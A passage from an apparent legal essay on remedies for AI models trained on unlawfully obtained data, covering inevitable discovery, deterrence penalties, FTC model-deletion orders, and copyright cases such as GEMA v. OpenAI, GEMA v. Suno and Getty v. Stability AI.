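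Police are more likely to succeed with an inevitable discovery argument when they can point to a routine that would have led them to the evidence. Farb's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* describes a case in which officers found pawn receipts during an illegal search of a home. The judge still admitted evidence from the pawn shop, because officers in firearms cases routinely checked records that would have led them there.

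### "We would have licensed it anyway"

Unlike the volunteers in Iowa, a developer who argues that it would have licensed the data would have needed someone else's consent. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material to Ross. Meta tried to license books, failed, and then used pirated copies. The refusal and the failed attempt are strong evidence that neither developer would have obtained a licence.

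A developer can more easily argue that it would have obtained the data lawfully if it only needed to buy a copy. Under Alsup's ruling, training on a lawfully purchased book doesn't require the author's permission, so Anthropic could claim that it would have bought the books and that no author could have stopped it. But buying a copy doesn't help if the training itself needs permission, as Judge Bibas of the Delaware district court ruled in Ross's case. The Third Circuit affirmed his decision. A court therefore has to decide whether the developer needed only a copy or also permission before it can decide whether the developer would have obtained what it needed.

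A developer that calls licensing impractical when it argues for fair use will have trouble arguing, at the remedy stage, that it would inevitably have bought a licence. Anthropic told Alsup that negotiating with rights holders would have cost more than the licences were worth, and that it would therefore have stopped either dealing with them or developing the technology. Alsup thought the evidence on that point could support either side.

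### Models trained only on permitted text

A developer might instead claim that it would have built an equally good model without the disputed books. Researchers have begun to test this by training models only on text they have permission to use.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues ran the largest such test in 2025, described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, old books, government documents and computer code. They then trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power. Comma was relatively good at coding and factual knowledge, and weaker on HellaSwag, a test of everyday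 common sense.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) examines a looser kind of permission. Many websites publish a file that asks automated programs not to collect their pages. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion weights, some on data collected in line with these requests and some on data collected regardless of them. As of January 2025, respecting the requests made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

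These results make it plausible that a developer could have built a useful small model lawfully, but they don't establish much more than that. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, eighteen times as many as the larger Comma run used. There may not be enough openly licensed text for a run of that size. Tests on small models may also miss what books contribute, since Comma is about the size of the Llama model on which Jia and Nagaraj detected no effect from Books3.

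The second study has another gap, because a website that doesn't object to automated collection hasn't necessarily agreed to it and may not own what it publishes. Someone who posts a pirated novel on a personal page can't give permission for the novelist.

If a model trained only on permitted text is just as capable, the tainted data gave the developer little advantage, which is a reason for a court not to take the developer's profits. But customers would also lose little if the court ordered the developer to retrain without the data, so the developer would have to argue against retraining on the basis of its cost.

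The studies also can't show what a particular company would have done. Common Pile, for example, didn't exist when Anthropic downloaded LibGen. A court should compare the tainted model with one the developer could have built from lawful data available at the time.

### Making piracy unprofitable

The bigger problem with inevitable discovery is that it weakens the incentive to obtain data lawfully. The majority in *Nix* wasn't worried about incentives, because a police officer can rarely calculate whether a court will decide that evidence would have turned up anyway, and officers still face discipline and lawsuits. But a company can make that calculation easily, because its lawyers can estimate the price of a licence and the risk of getting caught before anyone downloads a file.

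Suppose a licence costs *c*, and the probability that the owner detects the piracy and wins is *q*. If a developer that gets caught only has to pay for the licence it should have bought, piracy costs it *qc* on average. By the same reasoning that applied to the size of Anthropic's settlement, the total penalty *P* must satisfy

*P* ≥ *c*/*q*

With a licence that costs $10 million and a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the figures are:

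| Payment if caught | Average cost of piracy | Compared with buying the licence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.5 million | Saves $7.5 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | Saves $5 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | No difference |
| $60 million | $15 million | Costs $5 million more |

A penalty of $40 million only makes piracy break even. Piracy can also be faster than negotiating, and Anthropic pirated partly to save time. If releasing the model early is worth another $5 million, the break-even penalty rises to $60 million, or ($10 million + $5 million)/0.25.

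The formula also helps judge whether destruction would be excessive. If the developer spent $500 million building the model, destroying it costs at least twelve times the $40 million needed for deterrence. For destruction to be proportionate on deterrence grounds alone, the chance of detection would have to be about 2%, because $10 million divided by 0.02 is $500 million. A developer that hides its sources or launders the data through other models might well lower the chance that far.

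Nobody knows *q* precisely, though, since undetected piracy isn't recorded. Copyright law partly avoids the problem by setting minimum damages per work. For a book that costs $30, the $750 minimum is enough to deter piracy if the developer expects at least a 4% chance of paying it. But the minimum only applies to books that qualify for these damages. Anthropic paid an average of about $214 per file across all seven million downloads, because it paid nothing for most of them.

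High multiples can also deter lawful projects where the law is unclear. A developer that honestly believes its training is fair use might give up a lawful project to avoid the risk of a penalty of four times the licence fee. Courts could reserve the full *c*/*q* for deliberate wrongs, such as downloading from a site the developer knows to be illegal. Any amount above *c* is a penalty rather than disgorgement, so the court needs separate legal authority to impose it.

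A court can therefore accept that a developer would have obtained the data lawfully and still make the developer pay far more than the lawful price. Inevitable discovery would then be a reason to keep the model, and the penalty would remove the incentive to pirate. This is fairly close to the reasoning of the majority in *Nix*, which relied on other sanctions to discipline the police.

### What the developer should have to prove

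Even with a penalty, courts should keep the exception narrow, because nearly any company can say afterwards that it would have paid. The Eighth Circuit's approach is the better one to borrow. The developer should have to show that it was already on its way to obtaining the data lawfully when it broke the law. In practice, that means evidence of:

1. negotiations with a named owner, or an established practice of buying this kind of data, from before the piracy
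2. a budget that someone with authority had approved
3. an owner who was willing to sell, at a price the developer would have paid
4. terms that would have allowed commercial training, if the law required permission for it
5. delivery early enough for the training run

A draft contract that lacks only a signature would be strong evidence that the developer would have obtained the data lawfully, like the search organiser's map of the next county. An executive's testimony, years later, that the company had always intended to pay would be weak evidence. Messages from the time may help either side. Meta's internal discussions about licence fees suggest that it was willing to pay, but its failure to reach agreements is a good reason to doubt that it would have licensed the books.

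Brennan's demand for clear and convincing proof makes more sense here than it did in *Nix*. The body in *Nix* would have stayed beside the road until someone found it, but a negotiation for data can collapse at the last minute over price. The developer also controls most of the evidence about its own plans.

If the developer would have got the licence later, the exception should apply only in part. Suppose the developer pirated a database in January and would have received a lawful copy in July. It could keep the model, but it should give up what it earned from having the data six months early. If the owner would have licensed only 60% of the material, the developer has no inevitable discovery defence for the other 40%.

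## How FTC model deletion orders work

Since 2019 the FTC has ordered at least ten companies to destroy models or algorithms built from improperly obtained data. The deletion clauses make no exception for a company that also held the data lawfully, or would have obtained them lawfully, so companies that settle can't use either defence.

### From complaint to deletion

After an investigation, the FTC's commissioners vote on whether to file a complaint. In privacy cases, the complaint often alleges that the company deceived its users or broke the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's consent before a company collects a young child's data. By then, the company has usually agreed to settle. Wilf-Townsend notes that the agency works almost exclusively through settlements in this field, so judges seldom examine its evidence.

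Some settlements become orders of the Commission itself, as Everalbum's did, while others go to a federal judge for signature. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), a proposed settlement with the dating service OkCupid, contains the usual terms. The companies neither admit nor deny the allegations, and they give up any right to appeal.

A model deletion order also has to define what the company must destroy. Everalbum had to destroy all "affected work product", which meant "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the specified data. To comply, a company has to identify the data, every training run that used them, and every model those runs produced. It can't do this reliably without good records of which data went into which models.

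A deletion order may set a timetable. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), a proposed settlement with the location data company Kochava, sets one for data. If Kochava's subsidiary finds that it holds sensitive location data without people's consent, it must start deleting the data or making them non-sensitive within two days, and finish within 30. It can extend this to 90 days if it records its reasons, but it can't use the data for anything else in the meantime. A similar ban would be useful for models, because a company could otherwise use the old model to train its replacement in the last weeks before the deadline.

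Finally, the company reports to the agency under oath. OkCupid and its owner must file a sworn compliance report after one year. On 14 days' notice, the FTC can demand further sworn reports, documents and testimony. It can interview employees who agree to talk, and its staff can pose as customers. The order lasts 20 years.

Even these broad powers can't settle every question about a model. An investigator posing as a customer can find out whether a company still sells a face recognition tool, but the tool's output usually won't reveal which photographs trained it. No inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy of the weights, so the FTC has to rely on the company's records and on its employees' fear of committing perjury.

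### The wording from Cambridge Analytica to Mobilewalla

The FTC first used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users. According to the FTC, the firm falsely told users that it didn't collect identifiable information, then used their data to train ad-targeting algorithms. The table gives the wording of that order and later ones, as Wilf-Townsend quotes or describes them.

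| Company and year | Data | What the company had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' personal information | All "information or work product" that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, with algorithms and equations given as examples |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos in a storage app | Models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" using the data |
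| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Children's data from the Kurbo weight-loss app | Nearly the same as Everalbum |
| Ring, 2023 | Customers' video recordings | Models or algorithms that came even partly from "review and annotation" of the recordings, unless deletion is "technically infeasible" |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Children's data from an education service | Nearly the same as Everalbum |
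| Rite Aid, 2024 | Photos and videos of shoppers | Data, models or algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from them |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Location data | "Data products", including any model, algorithm or derived data developed "in whole or part" using the data |
| Avast, 2024 | Browsing data | Models, algorithms or software "based on" the data |
| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, 2025 | Location data | Similar to X-Mode |

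The deletion clauses in FTC orders are worded similarly, but small differences could decide a dispute. The Cambridge Analytica order covers "work product" of any kind, which could include a report or a mailing list, while the Everalbum order covers only models and algorithms.

The verb in a deletion order can affect whether the order covers distilled models. Suppose Everalbum had used its face recognition model to label millions of public photographs, then trained a second model on those labels. The second model would have "originated" partly from the users' photos, so the wording of the Cambridge Analytica order would cover it. Under the Everalbum order, a lawyer could argue that the company had not developed the second model "using" the users' photos. The word "derived" in the Rite Aid order makes that argument harder. Because the companies settled, no judge has had to choose between these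 readings.

Ring's order is narrower in two ways. It covers models that came from people reviewing and labelling the recordings, so it might not cover a model trained on recordings nobody had reviewed. It also excuses deletion that is "technically infeasible". Read literally, this exemption would apply only in unusual cases, such as software on devices the company no longer controls, because anyone can delete a file of weights. But if "deletion" meant removing only what the recordings had contributed, Ring could nearly always call it infeasible, since an engineer can't subtract one source from finished weights. The literal reading is better because the order requires Ring to delete the work product, not merely the recordings' influence on it.

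Rite Aid's case also differs because the FTC objected to a biased face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. Destroying the system protected other innocent shoppers from false accusations, which would have been a good reason to destroy it even if Rite Aid had obtained every photo properly.

### Cases in which companies kept their models

Two months before the Cambridge Analytica order, the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the fine would not reverse the "increased value" that YouTube's predictive algorithm had gained from "ill-gotten data". The FTC had also let Facebook keep technology it had built from improperly used face data. When the agency later ordered Everalbum to delete its models, Chopra called this "an important course correction".

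The FTC hasn't consistently required model deletion. In July 2023 it settled with Amazon over children's voice recordings that the company had kept from Alexa. Wilf-Townsend points out that Amazon didn't have to delete anything it had already built from the recordings, although some commentators list this as a model deletion case. Amazon only had to stop using recordings "for the creation or improvement" of its products once those recordings were due for deletion.

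Edmodo had received a model deletion order under the same children's privacy law less than a month earlier. Amazon's behaviour doesn't explain why it avoided one. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered several times over the years that it was failing to delete location information when customers asked, and each time it failed to fix the problem. A more likely and sensible reason, though this is a guess, is that Alexa's voice models had also learned from a huge number of lawful recordings, so deleting them would have destroyed far more than Amazon gained from breaking the law.

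In January 2025, four days after the date of the Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla orders, the FTC settled with the video game company Cognosphere. It had accused Cognosphere of collecting data unlawfully, but apparently didn't ask it to delete any models.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the image recognition company Clarifai, emailed one of OkCupid's founders. He had just realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with information about each user's location and demographic group.

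Clarifai paid nothing for OkCupid's user data and accepted no limits on its use, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with certain kinds of partner, or after giving users a chance to opt out. Clarifai wasn't such a partner, and nobody told the users. When users later asked, OkCupid denied giving Clarifai their information.

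On March 30, 2026, the FTC filed the complaint together with a settlement, after its commissioners voted 2–0 to do so. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that Clarifai had deleted the photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) described the deletion as "following" the settlement, which readers could easily take to mean that the settlement required it.

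The FTC's order forbids OkCupid and its corporate owner, Match, to mislead people about their privacy practices. It doesn't require anyone to delete data or models, and Clarifai isn't a party to it. On the day of the settlement, Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that it required neither deletion nor payment.

Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the data. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. This was the only reported assurance about the models, and Trahan had no order to enforce. Clarifai didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

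Clarifai also said it had not shared the data with third parties, but it could still have licensed a model to someone or built newer models from the old ones. The Next Web notes that nobody outside the company knows whether any such models still exist. Clarifai had almost twelve years to benefit from the photos, so by 2026 the original models may have been worth very little.

Adding the usual deletion clause to OkCupid's order wouldn't have helped much, because OkCupid didn't have the models. To get them deleted, the FTC would have needed a case against Clarifai, which it did not accuse of wrongdoing. The FTC's usual claim, that a company broke a promise, would have been hard to make against Clarifai, which had never promised OkCupid's users anything. Still, Clarifai had asked for the photos and knew they came from a dating site, so it should have wondered whether the people in them had agreed.

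The settlement may also reflect a change of policy. According to *FTC OkCupid Settlement*, a note by the law firm Venable, it was the agency's first privacy case under section 5 of the FTC Act since Andrew Ferguson became chair, and the order lacks the privacy programme that many earlier settlements required. On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford point out that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require data deletion either.

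The Kochava settlement, filed in May 2026, defines several kinds of location data but nothing equivalent to X-Mode's "data products". That suggests the FTC was less concerned with models this time, although an order can cover models without defining a term for them. The FTC's running list of cases, *Privacy and Security Enforcement*, includes later actions against Cox Media Group, the telehealth company Hims & Hers and others, but none of the headlines mentions model deletion. This is weak evidence that no deletion was required, because the headline about Avast mentioned a $16.5 million payment and a ban on selling browsing data, but not the models that Avast had to delete.

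### Where the FTC gets its authority

No statute or regulation specifically allows the FTC to order a company to destroy a model. In 2022 the agency invited comments on writing the remedy into a rule, but no such rule existed when Wilf-Townsend published his article in 2025.

The FTC relies on general powers to order model deletion. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, but gives little guidance on remedies. Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, argued in an article with two colleagues that the agency may order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", including model deletion.

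In court, the FTC can use section 13(b) to ask a judge for a permanent injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The judge weighs the interests of both sides and the public interest. A private plaintiff would normally also have to prove an injury that money can't repair, but the FTC doesn't.

The Supreme Court narrowed section 13(b) in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that it lets courts stop future misconduct but doesn't let them make a company hand over money for past misconduct. Wilf-Townsend thinks courts can still order model deletion after this ruling because it involves no payment and prevents future use of the model.

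He is probably right, but the ruling makes "algorithmic disgorgement" an awkward name for the remedy. Disgorgement takes away past gains, and *AMG* stopped the FTC from using section 13(b) to recover them in money. The agency has a better argument that continued use of the model would keep hurting people. That was plainly true of Rite Aid's system. It would be much harder to argue about a large model that the tainted data had barely affected, since destroying it would mostly punish the company for what it had already done.

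No company has challenged the FTC's power to order model deletion, so no court has ruled on it. A company might accept an order it considers unlawful because deleting one small model can cost less than paying lawyers for several years. Owners of much larger models would have good reason to challenge an order. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that OpenAI spent about $78 million training GPT-4 and that Google spent about $191 million on Gemini Ultra.

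### The supporters' case and the "no bad bytes" objection

Slaughter and her co-authors argued for deletion on the grounds that companies that collect data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm they develop with it. She wanted companies considering illegal collection to conclude that it was "not worth it".

The legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the lasting effect of deleted data on a model an "algorithmic shadow" and argues that ordering a company to delete only the data does not address this effect. She would make model deletion an individual right under privacy law, though she acknowledges that this could hurt smaller companies and discourage innovation.

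When it orders a model deleted, the FTC also doesn't have to work out how large a fine would deter the company, a calculation Chopra thought it had got wrong with YouTube. If nearly all of a model's value came from tainted data, deleting the model removes the gain without anyone having to calculate it.

The FTC sometimes can't impose a fine. According to Reuters, it had no authority to seek penalties for the violations it alleged against OkCupid. Since *AMG*, it also can't use section 13(b) to recover a company's profits. Unless the company agrees to pay, as Avast did, deletion may be the only part of an order that significantly burdens it. This is the best practical argument for keeping the remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy should cover every model the data affected.

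Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion can deter misconduct and prevent continuing harm. His objection is to the "no bad bytes" rule that the words "in whole or in part" create. One of his examples is Shakespeare, whose complete works contain 884,647 words. At roughly 100 tokens for every 75 words:

884,647 × 100/75 ≈ 1.18 million tokens

1.18 million ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 0.000009%

Shakespeare's works would therefore make up about one in 11 million of the tokens OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. The works are free for anyone to use, but if using them had been unlawful, the FTC's standard wording would have required OpenAI to destroy GPT-4.

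A token count can't measure what those works are worth to the model, but the FTC wouldn't have to prove that they were worth anything. True disgorgement would require that proof. Wilf-Townsend quotes a Massachusetts court's rule that the award should reflect the defendant's unjust enrichment "and no more".

The cost of deletion also doesn't depend on how badly the company behaved. If two companies misuse identical sets of photos, one might lose a $50,000 model and the other a $100 million model. The second company might have gained more from the photos, or it might have spent more on lawful data and computers. A "no bad bytes" rule requires deletion in either case.

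Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion was plausibly proportionate in the FTC's cases so far. Cambridge Analytica apparently acquired its Facebook data to build the targeting algorithms it had to delete. Everalbum had combined its users' photos with public datasets, but the users' photos were probably what made its model commercially valuable, since competitors could get the public data too. However, the FTC's complaints give few details about the models or how the companies trained them, so outsiders can't check whether the orders were proportionate.

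A sensible agency can avoid the worst results by choosing not to ask for model deletion, which is perhaps what the FTC did with Alexa. But other litigants can copy the FTC's wording. Texas sought model deletion when it sued Meta over biometric data, and a private claimant has little reason to worry about destroying too much.

Private claimants can bargain more easily than the FTC can. If a judge orders a company to destroy a model worth $10 million, the company can keep it by paying the claimant a few million dollars not to enforce the order. An agency that made this deal would be taking money to let a company keep benefiting from breaking the law, and it doesn't know how much the people whose data was used would want. An FTC order is therefore more likely to destroy something useful, so the agency has reason to be more careful than a private claimant. Wilf-Townsend would require courts and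 agencies to consider proportionality, blame and hardship before ordering deletion.

### Taint without the exceptions

The FTC's orders adopt the criminal courts' idea of taint but not the exceptions for independent source, inevitable discovery and attenuation. Omitting the independent source exception does the least damage. Besides public datasets, Everalbum apparently had photos from users in a few places where it hadn't misled people about face recognition. An order like Everalbum's doesn't stop a company from training a new model on such data, much as the agents in *Murray* could return with a warrant. The omission is harsher on a company that had already trained its model on a separate, lawful copy of the same data, because the orders' phrase "developed in whole or in part using" doesn't distinguish between copies clearly enough to protect it.

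Without an inevitable discovery exception, Everalbum couldn't keep its model by arguing that most users would have agreed if asked. That seems right, because the company could have asked at any time, and accepting that guess would reward it for not asking. The rule is less reasonable for a company that had nearly finished getting consent when it began training, since it could lose an expensive model for starting a few weeks early.

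The lack of an attenuation exception matters more as models become larger and companies build new ones from old ones. A company might train one model on misused photos, use it to label data for a second, and use the second to help train a third. The phrase "originated, in whole or in part" sets no limit on how remote the connection can be, so it could cover the third model even if nobody could measure any effect from the photos. In *Wong Sun*, the Supreme Court declined to treat evidence as tainted simply because it would not have been found without illegal police conduct.

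Outside the company, the orders cover too little. They bind the company that settled and those acting with it, so an independent customer that bought a copy of the model can generally keep using it. The company may have to delete a model only distantly derived from the original, even though a customer can keep an exact copy of the original. An attenuation rule based on what each model had retained and what its owner knew would treat both more sensibly.

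Companies can still raise all these arguments with FTC staff before they sign, and some may have succeeded. Amazon and Cognosphere kept their models, and Ring got its exemption. But the FTC has published no guidelines on when it will demand deletion, so companies negotiating later can't tell which arguments, if any, worked.

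## What copyright courts and data protection regulators can order

Unlike the FTC, American copyright judges have a statute that explicitly mentions destruction. European data protection regulators can order a company to erase a model if that is proportionate. Both can act without the developer's agreement, so they have to answer the objections that companies give up when they settle with the FTC.

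### Section 503(b)

Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court may include in its final judgment an order for the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of copyright. The order may also cover plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives and "other articles by means of which" the copies may be reproduced.

A novelist could argue that a model is a copy. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. A disk holding weights from which nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* can be extracted seems to fit. But section 503(b) lets a court order the destruction only of unlawful copies. Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models held compressed copies of books and still ruled that the training was fair use.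 On that reasoning, a court could order the pirated library destroyed, but not the model.

The novelist could also argue that the model is equipment for making copies. But the items on the statute's list usually exist to reproduce a particular work, while a chatbot also writes software and answers questions about tax. A photocopier can reproduce a novel too, and it would be odd to destroy one for that reason. However, a photocopier needs an original to copy from, so a model that can recite a book without one is closer to a master tape.

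Both arguments fail if a model learned from a book without retaining its text, as Llama may have done with *Sandman Slim*. Section 503(b) therefore doesn't cover the general skill that makes pirated books valuable to a developer.

### The eBay test

An author can also ask for an injunction forbidding the company to use the model. In *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case about online sales, the US Supreme Court held that a winning plaintiff isn't automatically entitled to one. The plaintiff must show that:

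1. it has suffered an irreparable injury
2. money and other ordinary legal remedies can't adequately compensate for that injury
3. an injunction is justified after weighing the hardship to each side
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest

The Court noted that it had taken the same approach in copyright cases. Section 503(b) doesn't mention these factors, but because it says only that a judge "may" order destruction, a judge would probably consider similar ones.

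For most books, the second factor favors the developer. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book in its settlement, which suggests that money can compensate for copying. The author has a better argument if the model keeps giving readers a free substitute for the book, because nobody can count the lost sales. Even then, a judge might prefer to order the developer to block those outputs. Hardship also favors the developer when one author's loss is small and the model cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

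In a separate opinion in *eBay*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that when a patent covers only a small component of a product and its owner wants an injunction mainly as leverage in negotiations, damages may well be enough. One novel is a very small component of a training set of trillions of tokens. Wilf-Townsend worries about the same kind of leverage with model deletion, which could turn a minor claim into a lawsuit that threatens the whole company.

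The public interest is likely to be the most political factor. Techstrong Research's *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026), which is openly critical of the government's position, reports that the United States has sided with AI companies against publishers in court. A judge doesn't have to accept the government's view, but would find it harder to conclude that destroying a major American model would not harm the public.

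Under *eBay*, a court weighs a remedy's benefits against its harms, much as the Supreme Court did when deciding whether to exclude evidence in *Leon* and *Herring*. A developer whose model gained almost nothing from training on a book can raise that point as part of this weighing, without a special exception for attenuation.

### Three American requests for destruction

Several publishers have asked for destruction anyway:

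- The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It asked the court to destroy GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles.
- Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Delaware in 2023 and later refiled the case in California. It sought the destruction of versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission.
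- Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI in April 2025 and asked for the destruction of datasets and models containing its work.

No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend published his article in 2025. Under section 503(b), a judge can order destruction only as part of a final judgment, and it isn't clear that any of these cases had reached one by late 2026. Most lawsuits settle before a final judgment, as the authors' case against Anthropic did. A request for destruction may therefore matter most as a bargaining tool, the use that worried Kennedy.

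### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has gone further on whether a model contains copies. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA on November 11, 2025. The details below come from LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

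Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, then asked for the chorus and verses. They had switched off web search in the versions they set up for the test. The answers contained clearly recognisable lyrics, which the judges found too long and complex to have been produced by chance.

OpenAI replied that a user can make a chatbot produce almost anything. It submitted as an example a riddle with thirteen questions whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed thirteen carefully designed questions to get the lines, while GEMA had only needed to ask for them.

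Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive directly or with technical help. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of a song although compression has removed some of the sound. OpenAI argued that nobody could point to a separate record of the lyrics inside the model. The judges answered that some image files also scatter their information, and that they didn't need to decide exactly how memorisation works, because it was enough that the lyrics were in the weights and could be reproduced.

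European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the judges applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to training that left complete song lyrics in the model's weights. They accepted that a developer may extract information such as grammar and word choice from a text, so a developer whose model keeps only that kind of information has a good defence.

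### What OpenAI has to do

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, describes the ban as covering storage on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringement and pay damages, but the court did not order it to destroy a model.

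In practice, the Munich Regional Court's ruling in GEMA v OpenAI could come close to an order to retrain. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers might comply by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining future versions. But a filter would leave the copies in the weights. OpenAI could instead buy a licence, remove the lyrics from the weights, or move the model to servers outside Germany. If it moved the model, it would still need to keep the lyrics out of its answers to German users.

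The judges refused OpenAI a grace period. German law sometimes lets an infringer pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, but only if the infringer was not at fault. The judges found OpenAI at least negligent. Like Powell's opinion in *Brown*, this rule is more lenient towards innocent mistakes.

GEMA can enforce the ban before the appeal is decided if it deposits money to cover OpenAI's losses in case the ruling is overturned. OpenAI wanted a large deposit because it expected to lose about 18 months of profits. The judges said OpenAI would have to limit its losses by training a new model, which OpenAI itself had said takes six months. They set the deposit at €200,000 for the ban on copies in the model and another €200,000 for the ban on outputs.

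This part of the ruling is unconvincing on proportionality. Nine lyrics contain perhaps a few thousand tokens, and retraining a large model to remove them could cost tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI's practical cost was smaller because it had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025. A slow lawsuit can therefore end with an order about a model the developer no longer needs.

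The Munich judges had declined to refer the case to the European Union's highest court, which already had a Hungarian case about AI and copyright, C-250/25, before it. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. *GEMA v Suno* (2026), by the law firm Bristows, described the appeal as still pending after GEMA won a second case that summer.

### GEMA v. Suno

GEMA won a second judgment on July 31, 2026, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The judgment, LG München I (2026), covers six pieces of music, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained on millions of recordings and had copied the disputed songs from YouTube by getting around a technical barrier to downloading.

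GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, and Suno produced similar music. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht" they entered the same request 176 times, and GEMA said it had selected the clearest example of infringement. A match selected from repeated attempts is weaker evidence than one produced by a single simple question. Still, one match in 176 attempts would be a rate of about 0.6%, above the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for passages from books. The comparison is loose because a similar melody is harder to define than an exact sequence of words.

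In GEMA's case against Suno, a German court banned the company from storing the disputed songs in a model's parameters in Germany and from copying them in the United States for training. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*, the court applied American law directly and rejected Suno's fair use defence. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court also found Suno had no lawful access to the songs. An American judge might well disagree about fair use, so GEMA could have trouble enforcing the ban on copying in the United States.

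### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached a different answer in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. It was left with an argument about importing the finished model. In British law, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty said this was true of the model's weights, even if they contained none of its photographs.

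Getty was making an argument very close to the poisonous tree argument when it asked the court to treat the model as unlawful because of how Stability had made it. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs. It therefore didn't matter that Stability had used copies of the photographs in training.

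In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point. The Freelance wrote in September 2026 that the Suno ruling "directly contradicted" hers. The two courts differ in how readily they treat weights as a copy, but they also had different evidence. GEMA had recovered song lyrics from ChatGPT, whereas Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. A British claimant who could extract whole works from a model would have a much stronger case than Getty did.

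TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, written just after both rulings, described parts of the Munich court's reasoning as helpful and others as unconvincing. It said the European Union's highest court might eventually have to settle the matter.

### What each answer means for destruction

The three countries' destruction laws resemble each other, but their rules on equipment differ in ways that matter for models:

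| Law | Copies a court can order destroyed | Equipment a court can order destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Act, section 503(b) | Copies made or used in violation of copyright | Articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced |
| German Copyright Act, section 98 | Copies made or distributed unlawfully, unless destruction is disproportionate | Devices that mainly served to make those copies, with the same limit |
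| UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, sections 99 and 114 | Infringing copies | Articles specifically designed or adapted for copying a particular work |

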